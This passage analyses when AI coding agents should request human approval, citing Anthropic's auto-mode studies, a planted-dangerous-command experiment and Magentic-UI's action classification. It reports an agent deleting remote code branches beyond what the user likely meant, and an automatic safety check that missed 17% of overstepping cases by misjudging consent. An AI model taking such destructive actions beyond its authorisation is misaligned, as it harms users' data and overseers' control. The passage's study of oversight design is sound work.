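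Too many requests also make each approval less meaningful. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of its permission requests and, over time, stop reviewing them closely. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. A later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers in an environment built for the study. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, says that researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89%.

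If the woman with the drive were that inattentive, she would approve 86% of harmful deletions, and asking her would be worth about 2.5, half as much as deleting without asking. But the company ran this study on its own product, and the testers had none of their own files at risk and saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. The result is a good reason not to ask about everything, but a rare question about one's own files may get a more careful answer. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic researchers warning that requiring approval for every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

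So someone has to decide which actions need approval, and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) treats this classification as the critical step. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model judges each click, and its errors can again affect whether the system asks for approval.

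Anthropic's automatic check has the same difficulty, because it makes an exception for actions the user has authorised and so depends on judging what the user meant. In one of the incidents that prompted the check, which closely resembles the drive example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code project. The agent deleted copies on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones. The check is supposed to block such an action because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

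A fixed rule avoids that question only if it ignores apparent consent and depends on something a program can verify, such as whether a backup exists. Anthropic's system lets the agent edit files within a project without a check, partly because version control lets the user review the edits. Similarly, if the assistant kept files deleted from the shared drive recoverable for a month, the harm from a wrong deletion might fall from 40 to 5. Deleting without asking would then be better if the probability of the harmful goal was below 0.6, and estimates of 0.017, 0.1 and 0.167 would all lead to the same correct choice. For a permanent deletion, the program would require her approval every time.
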